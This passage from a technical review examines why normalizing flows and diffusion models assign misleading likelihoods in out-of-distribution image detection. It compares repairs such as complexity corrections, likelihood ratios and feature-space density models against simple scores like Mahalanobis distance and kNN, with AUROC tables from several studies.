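Here $t$ and $s$ are neural networks that output a shift and a log-scale for every changed value, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The layer is invertible however complicated $t$ and $s$ are, because the copied part is still there to recompute them: $x_{\text{change}}=y_{\text{change}}\odot e^{-s}-t$. Its Jacobian is triangular,

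$$J=\begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ * & \mathrm{diag}(e^{s})\end{pmatrix},$$

and the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. The log-determinant is therefore just the sum of the outputs of $s$, and the complicated derivatives in the corner marked $*$ drop out. When layers follow one another their determinants multiply, so the logarithms add. Successive layers swap the two parts, so that every pixel changes eventually.

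For example, an image might have two neighbouring pixels with brightness (0.5, 0.52), and a layer might copy the first and change the second. If the networks output $t=-0.5$ and $s=\ln 10\approx 2.30$ for a first pixel of 0.5, the layer adds $t$ to the second pixel to get 0.02, then multiplies by $e^s=10$ to get 0.2. The latent vector is therefore (0.5, 0.2), and its log density under the Gaussian is $-\ln 2\pi-\tfrac12(0.5^2+0.2^2)\approx-1.98$. Adding $s$ gives the image a log density of 0.32, or a density of about 1.38. For the image (0.5, 1.0), the same steps give a latent vector of (0.5, 5) and a log density of −14.46 + 2.30 = −12.16, or a density of about 0.000005.

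In effect, the shift network predicts that the second pixel equals the first. If the prediction is good, the remainder is small, and the layer can magnify it tenfold without pushing the latent vector far from the origin. That magnification raises the density regardless of what the two pixels depict.

### House numbers with higher likelihood than the training images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a Glow flow on CIFAR-10 and compared the likelihood, or density, it gave to new CIFAR-10 images and to SVHN house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so lower figures mean higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference adds up to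 about 3,300 bits, so the flow gave a typical house number a density more than 990 orders of magnitude higher than it gave a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

Other pairs of datasets behaved the same way. A flow trained on FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, gave higher likelihood to the handwritten digits of MNIST. Flows trained on ImageNet or on CelebA, which contains celebrity faces, gave higher likelihood to house numbers. A PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and a variational autoencoder also failed. Averaging five separately trained flows hardly changed the gap. House numbers had higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Detection worked only in the reverse direction, where a flow trained on house numbers gave lower likelihood to CIFAR-10.

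The volume term looked like the culprit at first. House numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the latent term and much higher on the volume term. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow whose coupling layers only shift, so that the volume term is the same for every image, house numbers still came out ahead. For this restricted flow they could approximate the cause by expanding the log density to second order around the average image, which is roughly the same in both datasets:

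$$\mathbb E_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p]-\mathbb E_{\text{CIFAR-10}}[\log p]\approx\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\big).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the latent Gaussian and the $\alpha$'s depend on the flow's weights. The three constants are the differences between the variance of CIFAR-10 and the smaller variance of SVHN in each colour channel. The right-hand side cannot be negative, whatever the weights. SVHN images have about the same average as CIFAR-10 images and vary less around it, so they lie where the density is high. Reducing the variance of images by making them greyer raised their likelihood, as the formula predicts.

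The approximation is crude, as its authors admit, but it is relevant to comparing simple and richer models. A single Gaussian makes the same error when OOD data vary less than the ID data, so the flow's flexibility neither caused nor fixed this part of the failure.

### What the coupling layers learn

Maximum likelihood barely constrains the density of OOD images, so the architecture has to determine it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore examined what individual coupling layers compute. Their baseline flows failed about as badly as other researchers' flows. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, RealNVP had an AUROC of 0.060 and Glow had 0.055.

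A flow trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN separated the two clearly, so a lack of capacity does not explain the failure. However, this training did not generalize to other data. A flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA still gave SVHN images about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images.

They found that the real networks behaved much like the toy example with two pixels. RealNVP's usual mask is a checkerboard, so a layer changes the pixels on the black squares using those on the white squares, and each changed pixel has known neighbours on every side. Neighbouring pixels in any natural image tend to have similar colours. In flows trained only on clothing, the shift networks predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits very well. The scale outputs were largest in backgrounds and other single-colour patches, where prediction is easiest, which is why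 plain images get such high likelihoods. The latent vectors also looked like the images they came from. When the latent vector of a digit was arranged as a picture, the digit's outline was still visible.

Removing the neighbouring pixels did not solve the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues built a small three-layer flow in which each layer changes the top half of the image using the bottom half, or the reverse. The first layer predicted its half poorly, as expected. The second and third layers reconstructed theirs almost perfectly, even for digits, although the top of an unfamiliar digit cannot be inferred from its bottom. This was possible because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling-layer co-adaptation, and suspect that it also happens with checkerboard masks, where it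 is harder to see.

They tried two changes to block these shortcuts. The first was a new mask, the cycle-mask, which divides the image into quadrants and changes each using the previous one, so information about a quadrant has to pass through several layers before it comes back. The second was a bottleneck in the shift and scale networks, which reduces their internal signal to as few as 10 numbers, too few to copy pixels.

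In these experiments, both architectural changes reduced the failure but did not remove it, and they helped more on clothing than on faces. On FashionMNIST, the cycle-mask gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits, reversing the usual order. Bottlenecks of 10, 50 and 100 numbers did the same, and the narrower ones separated the two sets better, with no loss of likelihood on clothing. On CelebA, either change moved the likelihood of faces closer to that of house numbers, but faces stayed slightly lower.

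### The same kind of flow on features

Kirichenko and colleagues then kept the flow's purpose but changed its input. They ran CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN through an EfficientNet classifier trained on ImageNet and fitted RealNVP flows to the resulting 1,792-feature vectors. The AUROCs for pixels and features were as follows:

| ID data | OOD data | RealNVP on pixels | RealNVP on features |
|---|---|---|---|
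| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.9999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.9998 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The model class and training objective are the same in both columns, so most of the difference must come from the input. High dimension alone cannot explain the failure on pixels, because the features have 1,792 dimensions, more than half the pixels' 3,072. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because a feature vector has no neighbouring pixels that a checkerboard mask could make use of, and the flows on features used fully connected shift and scale networks while the pixel flows used convolutional ones. The flows on features also benefit from the EfficientNet's training on over a million labelled photographs, none of which were used to train the pixel flows.

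A similar check on two tabular datasets of particle-physics measurements, with 15 and 50 columns, gave intermediate results. Flows trained on one class and tested on the other reached AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88. The columns are already fairly high-level quantities, so the results fit the idea that the kind of input matters more than whether a neural network produced it.

CIFAR-10 against SVHN is the exception in the table. No person would confuse this far-OOD pair, yet the flow on features ranks more than a quarter of the image pairs in the wrong order. Good features evidently do not guarantee that a flow will perform well. Kirichenko and colleagues did not fit a Gaussian or a nearest-neighbour score to the same 1,792 features, so their experiment does not show whether the flow did better than a simple score would have. Later studies fit both a flow and a simple score to the same features.

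### Image complexity and background

Other researchers still trained on raw pixels but tried to correct the likelihood. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attributed the likelihood's failure to the simplicity of the OOD images. When they averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until only one colour was left, the likelihood under a CIFAR-10 flow rose at each step. Across a dozen datasets, the size of an image after lossless compression had a correlation below −0.9 with its log-likelihood, so compressed size alone would have detected OOD images about as well as the flow did.

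Their repair subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$, in bits per dimension, from the flow's own figure:

$$S(x)=-\tfrac1d\log_2p(x)-L(x),$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. A compressor that needs few bits for an image implicitly gives it high probability, so $S$ is a log-likelihood ratio between a general-purpose model of images and the flow. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. On CIFAR-100, a near-OOD set, the gain was from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow, and only from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN.

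Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, arrived at a similar repair from DNA. They trained a recurrent network on bacterial sequences and noticed that likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which says little about whether a bacterium is new. In images the equivalent is the background. The likelihood of clothing and digit images under a PixelCNN++ had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels. If an input consists of independent background and semantic parts, its likelihood is a product,

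$$p(x)=p(x_B)\,p(x_S),$$

and dividing by the likelihood under a second model that knows only the background cancels the first factor. They trained this second model on corrupted inputs, replacing random pixels or letters often enough to destroy the content but keep the overall statistics. Relative Mahalanobis distance follows the same logic with two Gaussians.

The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits, from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.626 to 0.755 for bacteria discovered after those in the training data. Ren and colleagues chose the corruption rate using other OOD data, which is a practical drawback. A rerun in *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) produced slightly lower AUROCs, possibly because its PixelCNN++ was smaller.

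Ren and colleagues' baselines include an early test of a simple score, Mahalanobis distance on the features of a small classifier. It reached 0.942 for clothing against digits, far above the raw likelihood and not far below the ratio. On the bacteria it reached only 0.525, close to chance and below the raw likelihood. Weak features are a likely reason, since the DNA classifier had a single convolutional layer, but Ren and colleagues point to how closely related the old and new bacteria are.

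These accounts are largely compatible with the one based on coupling layers. Simple images and plain backgrounds are easy to predict from neighbouring pixels, and Kirichenko and colleagues present their mechanism as the reason complexity and background matter. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, object that PixelCNN fails in the same way but has no coupling layers. The objection seems right about co-adaptation, but PixelCNN also predicts each pixel from others nearby, so PixelCNN and flows could easily share a reliance on local correlations.

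### Typical images and thin regions

The typicality test can detect house numbers because it also flags unusually high likelihoods, but in experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues it needed several images at once to do so. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. A flow trained on CelebA gave faces and CIFAR images nearly identical distributions of likelihood, so the test had almost no difference to detect.

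Osada and colleagues attribute this to image complexity. They simplified CIFAR-10 images by averaging blocks of pixels, or made them more complex by adding noise, and passed them through five flow architectures. Simpler images landed closer to the origin of the latent space, and more complex ones landed farther away. Typical images lie in a shell with a radius of about 55.4 for 3,072 dimensions, and an unfamiliar image should land outside it. House numbers are unfamiliar but also simple, and Osada and colleagues think the two effects happen to cancel, leaving these images on the shell. The researchers therefore used the large flow as a feature extractor for a small density model, a Gaussian mixture fitted to two numbers per image, its complexity and its latent likelihood. They report that this method detected every OOD set they tried.

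Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, argue that a flow can assign high density to simple images yet never generate them because the volume around those images is tiny. They illustrate this with a three-dimensional model that puts nearly all its probability on a thin sheet and a small share $\delta$ on a distant thin thread. If the sheet has sides of length 1, the thread has length 1, and both have thickness $\varepsilon$, the density at the centre of the thread is about $\delta/\varepsilon$ times that at the centre of the sheet. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the thread is ten times as dense as the sheet but produces only one sample in a thousand.

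The two regions differ in local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the model's distribution spreads out around a point. Kamkari and colleagues accept an image as in-distribution only if both its likelihood and this dimension are high. They explain why such regions can exist without worsening the model's fit, but rely on Kirichenko's local correlations to explain why images of house numbers fall into one.

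### Pixel-based detectors in 2026

The most recent repair ignores the likelihood altogether. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use a continuous flow, which moves an image gradually to its latent vector by following a learned velocity field. If the image is ID, the 3,072 entries of that vector should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and this is something one can test on a single image. One statistic compares the distribution of the entries with the bell curve. Another looks for repeating patterns through the power spectrum, whose standard deviation equals its mean for pure noise and exceeds it when entries are correlated. The final score is the more extreme of the two, relative to held-out ID images. They ran the earlier repairs on the same flows, with these AUROCs:

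| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

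The complexity correction works well for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but it performs worse than the raw likelihood when the ID data are faces. Researchers developed many of these corrections to fix one well-known failure, and they may not work elsewhere. The noise test is much more reliable, but large patches of constant colour remain in the latent vector even for ID images and cause false alarms.

The noise test does better than the flow on EfficientNet features at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN (0.946 versus 0.733), but much worse at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CelebA (0.671 versus 0.9999). Results on the second pair are sensitive to how the images are prepared. A diffusion-based detector by Heng and colleagues scored 0.999 when the smaller CIFAR-10 images were enlarged, apparently because it detected blur, but 0.502 when the CelebA faces were shrunk instead. Bomatter and colleagues therefore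 shrank the faces to CIFAR's resolution.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The method adds noise to an image at many levels, uses the model to remove the noise, and compares the result with the original in pixel values, structure, texture and perceived similarity. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector based on decision trees, then scores these measurements. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the method's average AUROC over five kinds of OOD data was 0.826, against 0.842 for Mahalanobis distance, a difference little larger than the variation between runs. With ImageNet as ID data, the method averaged 0.740 and Mahalanobis distance 0.640.

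The elaborate method does beat Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet, though it needs more computation per image. But one of its measurements compares images in the feature space of another pretrained network, so it no longer works from pixels alone. Mahalanobis distance's average of 0.640 is also low for OOD sets that include handwritten digits, so a stronger feature extractor might well put it ahead.

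## Experiments that replace the simple score with a richer density model

Kirichenko and colleagues did not compare a simple score with their flows on features. Measuring what a flow adds requires keeping the same frozen extractor and ID images and changing only the density model. Researchers have since run roughly this experiment with Gaussian mixtures, flows and diffusion models.

### Letting the classes differ in shape

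The class-conditional Gaussians behind Mahalanobis distance already form a mixture, with one component per class and one covariance for all of them. The smallest step up is to let the covariances differ. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, take this step from a model called a Dirichlet process mixture, in which every new point has some chance of starting a new cluster. If class $k$ has $N_k$ training vectors $D_k$, the log-odds that a vector $z$ belongs to a known class are

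$$\log\frac{\sum_k N_k\,p(z\mid D_k)}{\alpha\,p(z)},$$

where $p(z\mid D_k)$ is the density predicted from class $k$, $p(z)$ is the density expected of a cluster not yet seen, and $\alpha$ sets how readily new clusters appear. An outlier is a point that probably starts its own cluster.

Linderman and colleagues prove that when classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, this quantity is close to relative Mahalanobis distance, up to sign, a factor of two and a constant. The approximation requires plenty of data per class and classes that are tight compared with the spread of the whole dataset. A small difference remains because the mixture adds up the evidence from all classes, while relative Mahalanobis distance uses only the closest one. For equally weighted classes, this changes the score by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 6.9 for ImageNet's thousand classes.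 On CIFAR features, the two scores gave nearly identical AUROCs.

Sharing one covariance across classes is a simplification, because Linderman and colleagues found that the covariances of the ImageNet classes in the features of a vision transformer (ViT) differed by more than sampling error could explain. Each class has only about 1,200 images, too few to estimate a full covariance, so they used a prior that pulls each class's covariance towards the average, with a strength estimated from the data. The "full" version keeps all the entries of the covariance matrix, the "diagonal" version keeps only the variances, and the "coupled" version also lets all of a class's variances rise or fall together. Each cell below gives the AUROC on near-OOD and then far-OOD data.

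| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.854 / 0.902 | 0.589 / 0.693 | 0.790 / 0.926 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.924 | 0.802 / 0.830 | 0.800 / 0.926 |
| Mixture, full | 0.906 / 0.935 | 0.792 / 0.812 | 0.707 / 0.863 |
| Mixture, diagonal | 0.891 / 0.909 | 0.792 / 0.829 | 0.806 / 0.909 |
| Mixture, coupled | 0.883 / 0.907 | 0.781 / 0.793 | 0.810 / 0.907 |

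The best gain over relative Mahalanobis distance is about 0.01, and the full version is 0.09 worse on near-OOD data for ImageNet. Switching between the two simple scores makes a much larger difference, 0.21 on CIFAR-100. The full version did perform clearly better in two-dimensional simulations where the classes differed in shape and had few points each. But real features have hundreds of dimensions. The full version stopped improving once Linderman and colleagues kept more than about 128 of them, so the prior evidently does not prevent overfitting.

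A mixture fitted without labels can do worse than one Gaussian. Järve and colleagues fitted a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance and a Gaussian mixture to the features of a ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier. Across three ID datasets, each with a near and a far test group, the single Gaussian did better in five of the six comparisons. A kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of density on every training vector, came last in all six, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61. The kNN score, which makes equally few assumptions about the distribution's shape, had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.93 on features from the same networks. So a flexible estimator can fail for reasons largely unrelated to its flexibility, such as a badly chosen bump width.

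### A flow that starts as a Gaussian

*Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (Zisselman and Tamar, 2020) introduced a flow that starts from a Gaussian model. If a flow has only a linear step, $x=Az+b$, where $z$ follows a standard Gaussian, then $x$ is Gaussian with mean $b$ and covariance $AA^\top$. Maximizing the likelihood sets these to the mean and covariance of the training features, which gives the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance.

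The residual flow starts with a linear step equivalent to fitting a Gaussian, then adds ten coupling layers whose shift and scale networks initially output zero. Before training, each layer therefore copies its input, and the flow ranks inputs exactly as the Gaussian does. Training then adjusts the layers to fit the features better than the Gaussian. On the first-layer features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as OOD data, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.970. During training, an ordinary flow's AUROC rose erratically to 0.970, while the residual flow's rose steadily to 0.984.

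The full detector combines several layers of the network, as Lee and colleagues' does, and changes each input slightly to raise its score. When Zisselman and Tamar tuned both methods on deliberately perturbed ID images instead of OOD data, the residual flow beat Mahalanobis distance in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest gain came when a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 was tested with LSUN, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, as the OOD data. The AUROC rose from 0.662 to 0.872.

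When OOD images are available for tuning, Mahalanobis distance reaches 0.982 on the same pair and the residual flow reaches 0.990. Better choices of the layer weights and the size of the input change improved the simple score's result by 0.32, whereas replacing the Gaussian added less than 0.01 once both methods were well tuned. Part of the flow's apparent advantage came from its robustness to bad tuning. That robustness is useful because real OOD data are rarely available in advance, but it is weak evidence that the features need a richer density model.

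These results come from intermediate layers, where, as Zisselman and Tamar point out, there is no particular reason to expect Gaussian features. Most later experiments use only the penultimate layer and include harder OOD data than scenes and house numbers.

### One epoch of Glow

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, fitted a Glow flow with ten blocks to the penultimate features of frozen classifiers, without using labels. They scaled every feature vector to length 1 and trained the flow for a single epoch, one pass through the training data. Their strongest competitor was usually ReAct, which caps the largest 10% of a classifier's feature values and then computes the energy score. With ImageNet as ID data, the AUROCs were as follows:

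| Extractor | Detector | Textures | iNaturalist | SUN | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Glow | 0.982 | 0.818 | 0.786 | 0.725 |
| ResNet-50 | ReAct | 0.904 | 0.964 | 0.944 | 0.919 |
| Swin-T | Glow | 0.929 | 0.922 | 0.820 | 0.770 |
| Swin-T | ReAct | 0.855 | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.793 |

SUN and Places are collections of scenes. Cook and colleagues summarize these results as an advantage on far-OOD data, which holds if Textures is the only far-OOD set. But OpenOOD also puts iNaturalist in the far group, and the flow on ResNet-50 features trails by almost 0.15 on iNaturalist. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the flow did best on house numbers, at 0.961. With CIFAR-100, its 0.859 was level with maximum softmax probability and below the energy score's 0.884.

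The main results contain no Mahalanobis or kNN score. ReAct and the energy score are computed from the classifier's outputs, so beating them on Textures may only mean that the features hold more information about textures than the outputs do. A Gaussian fitted to the same unit-length features might have captured that information too.

Scaling the features was essential. Without it, AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.498 on iNaturalist with ResNet-50, and from 0.859 to 0.577 on CIFAR-100 with the CIFAR-10 network. Cook and colleagues explain that longer feature vectors tend to come with more confident classifications, so an unusually clear photograph of a cat can get a low density because its vector length is rare. Simple scores can use the same scaling, as kNN already does, so a fair test would apply it to both the simple scores and the density model.

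The flow's performance also depended on the extractor. Across 80 ImageNet classifiers, its AUROC on Textures correlated at 0.72 with how tightly images of the same class cluster in feature space.

### Why a better fit can detect less

The most surprising result is that detection got worse with longer training. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.961 after one epoch to 0.844 after 1,000. The flow kept assigning higher density to its training images, but the density of SVHN images rose too, and the two groups overlapped more. Overfitting contributed, because the density of held-out CIFAR-10 images fell behind that of the training images and moved closer to that of SVHN images. But detection began to decline long before the fit to held-out ID images did, so stopping at the best held-out likelihood would have been far too late.

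A more accurate density model can be a worse detector. In the earlier example with a thousand features, the OOD data differ from the ID data only in the first feature, and ranking inputs by the true ID density gives an AUROC of 0.56. If a half-trained model has the first feature right but assigns the other 999 a variance of 100 instead of 1, its log density for a typical ID input is about 1,800 lower than the true one, which makes it a very poor density model. But the irrelevant features contribute a hundredth as much to its squared distance, so its AUROC is about 0.96. Further training would correct the 999 variances, which would greatly raise the likelihood but lower the AUROC to 0.56.

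Nobody has shown that this happens inside Cook and colleagues' flow, but the example shows that there is no contradiction. It also fits their explanation that detection depends on the difference between two distributions, while training fits only one of them. Their comparison of architectures is consistent with this explanation too. With CIFAR-100 as OOD data, RealNVP reached 0.863, Glow 0.859 and Residual Flows 0.803, although Residual Flows (an earlier architecture, distinct from Zisselman and Tamar's) are the best density estimators of the three.

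Under-training is hard to apply in practice because the best number of epochs varies with the OOD data, the flow and the extractor, and cannot be inferred from the ID data. Cook and colleagues discovered the effect of under-training by monitoring the AUROC on an OOD test set. They then used the same epoch throughout, which avoids tuning each result separately but does not guarantee that this epoch suits a new extractor.

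Zisselman and Tamar saw AUROC rise throughout training, but their curve covers only 300 training iterations of a flow that started as a Gaussian. The two findings could both be right if the flow learns the broad shape of the data first and then mostly learns detail that OOD inputs share.

### Flows that use class labels

Standard flows also have difficulty with classifier features because the features form separate clusters. The flow has to produce these clusters from a single Gaussian with a continuous, invertible map, which can stretch the Gaussian but cannot split it into separate pieces. *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows in two dimensions that thin filaments of density then connect clusters that should be separate. An OOD input that lands on a filament can get a density that is much too high.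 This error is milder than that of a single Gaussian fitted to two classes, whose density peaks in the empty space between them. To address it, the paper replaces the flow's single Gaussian with a more flexible starting distribution for each class.

*FlowCon* (Aathreya and Canavan, 2024) also gives the flow class information. It trains one RealNVP on penultimate features with an additional loss that pulls images of the same class towards the same region of the latent space and pushes other classes away. One motive was to need fewer flows than Zisselman and Tamar's method, which uses one for every class and layer, or 400 for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18.

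Aathreya and Canavan also ran the older methods on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and in reverse. Each column heading lists the ID dataset, then the classifier.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.765 | 0.729 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.639 | 0.654 | 0.425 | 0.430 |
| Residual flow | 0.764 | 0.534 | 0.583 | 0.592 |
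| FlowCon | 0.940 | 0.852 | 0.828 | 0.670 |

The residual flow beats Mahalanobis distance in three of the four columns but loses to maximum softmax probability, the simplest baseline, in all four. FlowCon does very well on ResNet-18 but does worse than maximum softmax probability on WideResNet, whose features have only 128 dimensions.

Part of FlowCon's advantage over Mahalanobis distance may come from a weak baseline. The Mahalanobis score of 0.639 in the first column looks low, because Linderman and colleagues got 0.854 with the same method on near-OOD data, using another ResNet-18. Their near-OOD group also includes Tiny ImageNet, and the networks differ, but a gap this large suggests that the multi-layer version used here was badly tuned for these data. The comparison also has no kNN score. FlowCon is sensitive to the weight of its likelihood loss. On far-OOD data with CIFAR-100 and WideResNet,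 its AUROC was 0.836 with a weight of 0.07, but 0.756 with 0.05 and 0.758 with 0.3. Aathreya and Canavan used 0.07, and they give no way to find that value from ID data alone.

### Training the extractor and the flow together

The flows described so far modeled a classifier's features without affecting them. In 2022 Cao and Zhang trained the flow and the classifier together in what they called a deep hybrid model, so that the flow could also shape the features. They reported 100% detection on several common benchmarks but did not release their code.

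A 2024 reimplementation of the model was competitive with other detectors after an extensive search over configurations, but it never reached 100% and was very sensitive to its settings. It also did poorly on photographs of native and invasive stink bugs in New Zealand, where the species look much alike. The likely cause is a conflict between the two training objectives that can make the feature space collapse.

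The change-of-variables formula shows why a flow's objective rewards an extractor for shrinking its features. If an extractor shrinks all of its 512 features to a tenth of their size, the density of the features rises by a factor of $10^{512}$, although the extractor has learned nothing about the images. The classifier's objective counteracts this by keeping the classes apart, but it doesn't reward preserving differences that don't help distinguish the known classes, and those may be the differences that mark an OOD input. Cao and Zhang's design relies on a constraint meant to make the extractor preserve the densities of the original inputs, but tests on synthetic data showed that the constraint does not achieve this. Freezing the extractor prevents the problem, because the flow then cannot change the features.

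### Diffusion models on features

A diffusion model defines a smooth path from any feature vector $z_0$ to a noise vector $z_1$. If $v$ is the velocity along the path, the log density is

$$\log p_0(z_0)=\log p_1(z_1)+\int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v(z_t,t)\,dt .$$

The integral serves as a flow's volume term, adding up how much the path stretches space. Computing the divergence $\nabla\cdot v$ exactly would require the trace of a large Jacobian $J$ at every step. In practice, one draws a random vector $\epsilon$ with entries of $+1$ or $-1$ and uses $\epsilon^\top J\epsilon$, whose average is the trace. The network doesn't need coupling layers, so it can have almost any form.

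Järve and colleagues trained such a model on ResNet-18 features for 2,000 epochs. They scored inputs either by the full density $p_0$ or by the density of the endpoint alone, $p_1$, and compared the results with OpenOOD's published scores. These AUROCs again give near-OOD data first:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 |
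| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.802 / 0.829 | 0.826 / 0.881 |
| Diffusion, full density | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.522 / 0.638 |
| Diffusion, endpoint only | 0.894 / 0.925 | 0.759 / 0.781 | 0.591 / 0.711 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.709 / 0.772 |

The diffusion model scores below kNN in every column. On CIFAR it is far better than a diagonal Gaussian, which ignores the classes and the correlations between features. On ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, even the diagonal Gaussian scores higher. Järve and colleagues suspect that the diffusion network was too small or poorly tuned for 200 classes, and its near-OOD AUROC of 0.522 does look more like a training failure than a property of the features. The comparison does not include plain Mahalanobis distance.

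They also tried a third score, which does not use the likelihood. They added heavy noise to a feature vector, measured how well the model predicted the noise under each of the classifier's five most probable classes, and checked whether one class stood out. The score reached 0.809 and 0.857 on ImageNet-200, much better than the likelihoods but below both simple scores. It needs a classifier, so it would not work with a self-supervised extractor.

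### The same diffusion model on nine extractors

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest comparison in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They fitted a diffusion model to the features of each of nine extractors, using the same design and settings, with ImageNet as ID data. They averaged AUROCs over OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O, and they treat ImageNet-O as near-OOD. For the six supervised extractors, they also fitted two methods that use labels, a class-conditional diffusion model and Mahalanobis distance.

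| Extractor | kNN | Diffusion | Mahalanobis, with labels | Diffusion, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.964 |
| Swin | 0.922 | 0.916 | 0.922 | 0.920 |
| DeiT | 0.855 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.838 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.897 | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.841 |
| RepVGG | 0.878 | 0.820 | 0.861 | 0.834 |
| BiT | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.866 | 0.828 |
| DINOv2 | 0.931 | 0.932 | – | – |
| DINO | 0.873 | 0.872 | – | – |
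| MAE | 0.666 | 0.638 | – | – |

The paper's main result is for ViT, where the label-free diffusion model beats kNN by 0.027 and the class-conditional one has the highest average. But Mahalanobis distance comes within 0.004 of that average on the same features. On the other five supervised extractors, diffusion does worse than the simple score both with and without labels. The gaps are largest on the three convolutional networks, ResNet-50d, RepVGG and BiT. Their features have at least 2,048 dimensions, compared with 768 for ViT, and Ding and colleagues suggest that they might need a larger diffusion network.

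Changing the extractor made far more difference than changing the score. The kNN average ranges from 0.666 on MAE to 0.931 on DINOv2, while the largest gap between kNN and diffusion on any extractor is 0.065. MAE's features are poor for detection regardless of the model fitted to them.

The results weakly suggest that diffusion does relatively better as features improve. On the three extractors with the best kNN results, ViT, DINOv2 and Swin, it wins on ViT, ties on one of the others and loses by 0.006 on the other. On the weaker extractors it mostly loses by more. However, the three stronger extractors are all transformers with at most 1,024 features, so the pattern may reflect the number of dimensions instead. When labels are used, even the advantage on ViT nearly disappears.

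Ding and colleagues' label-free comparison omits the single Gaussian but includes the Residual score, a simple linear method that measures the length of the part of a feature vector outside the directions of largest variance. Residual beats label-free diffusion on seven of the nine extractors, all except ViT and DINOv2. On DINO it scores 0.900, higher than both diffusion and kNN.

Their training experiment contradicts the one with Glow. They varied the depth, learning rate and number of epochs of a diffusion model on DINOv2 features and found that models that fit held-out ID images better also detected OOD images better. Järve and colleagues likewise found that the full density could not separate ID from OOD data after 59 epochs but could after 1,999. A better density fit evidently helps on some features and hurts on others, and an engineer cannot tell which case applies without OOD data.

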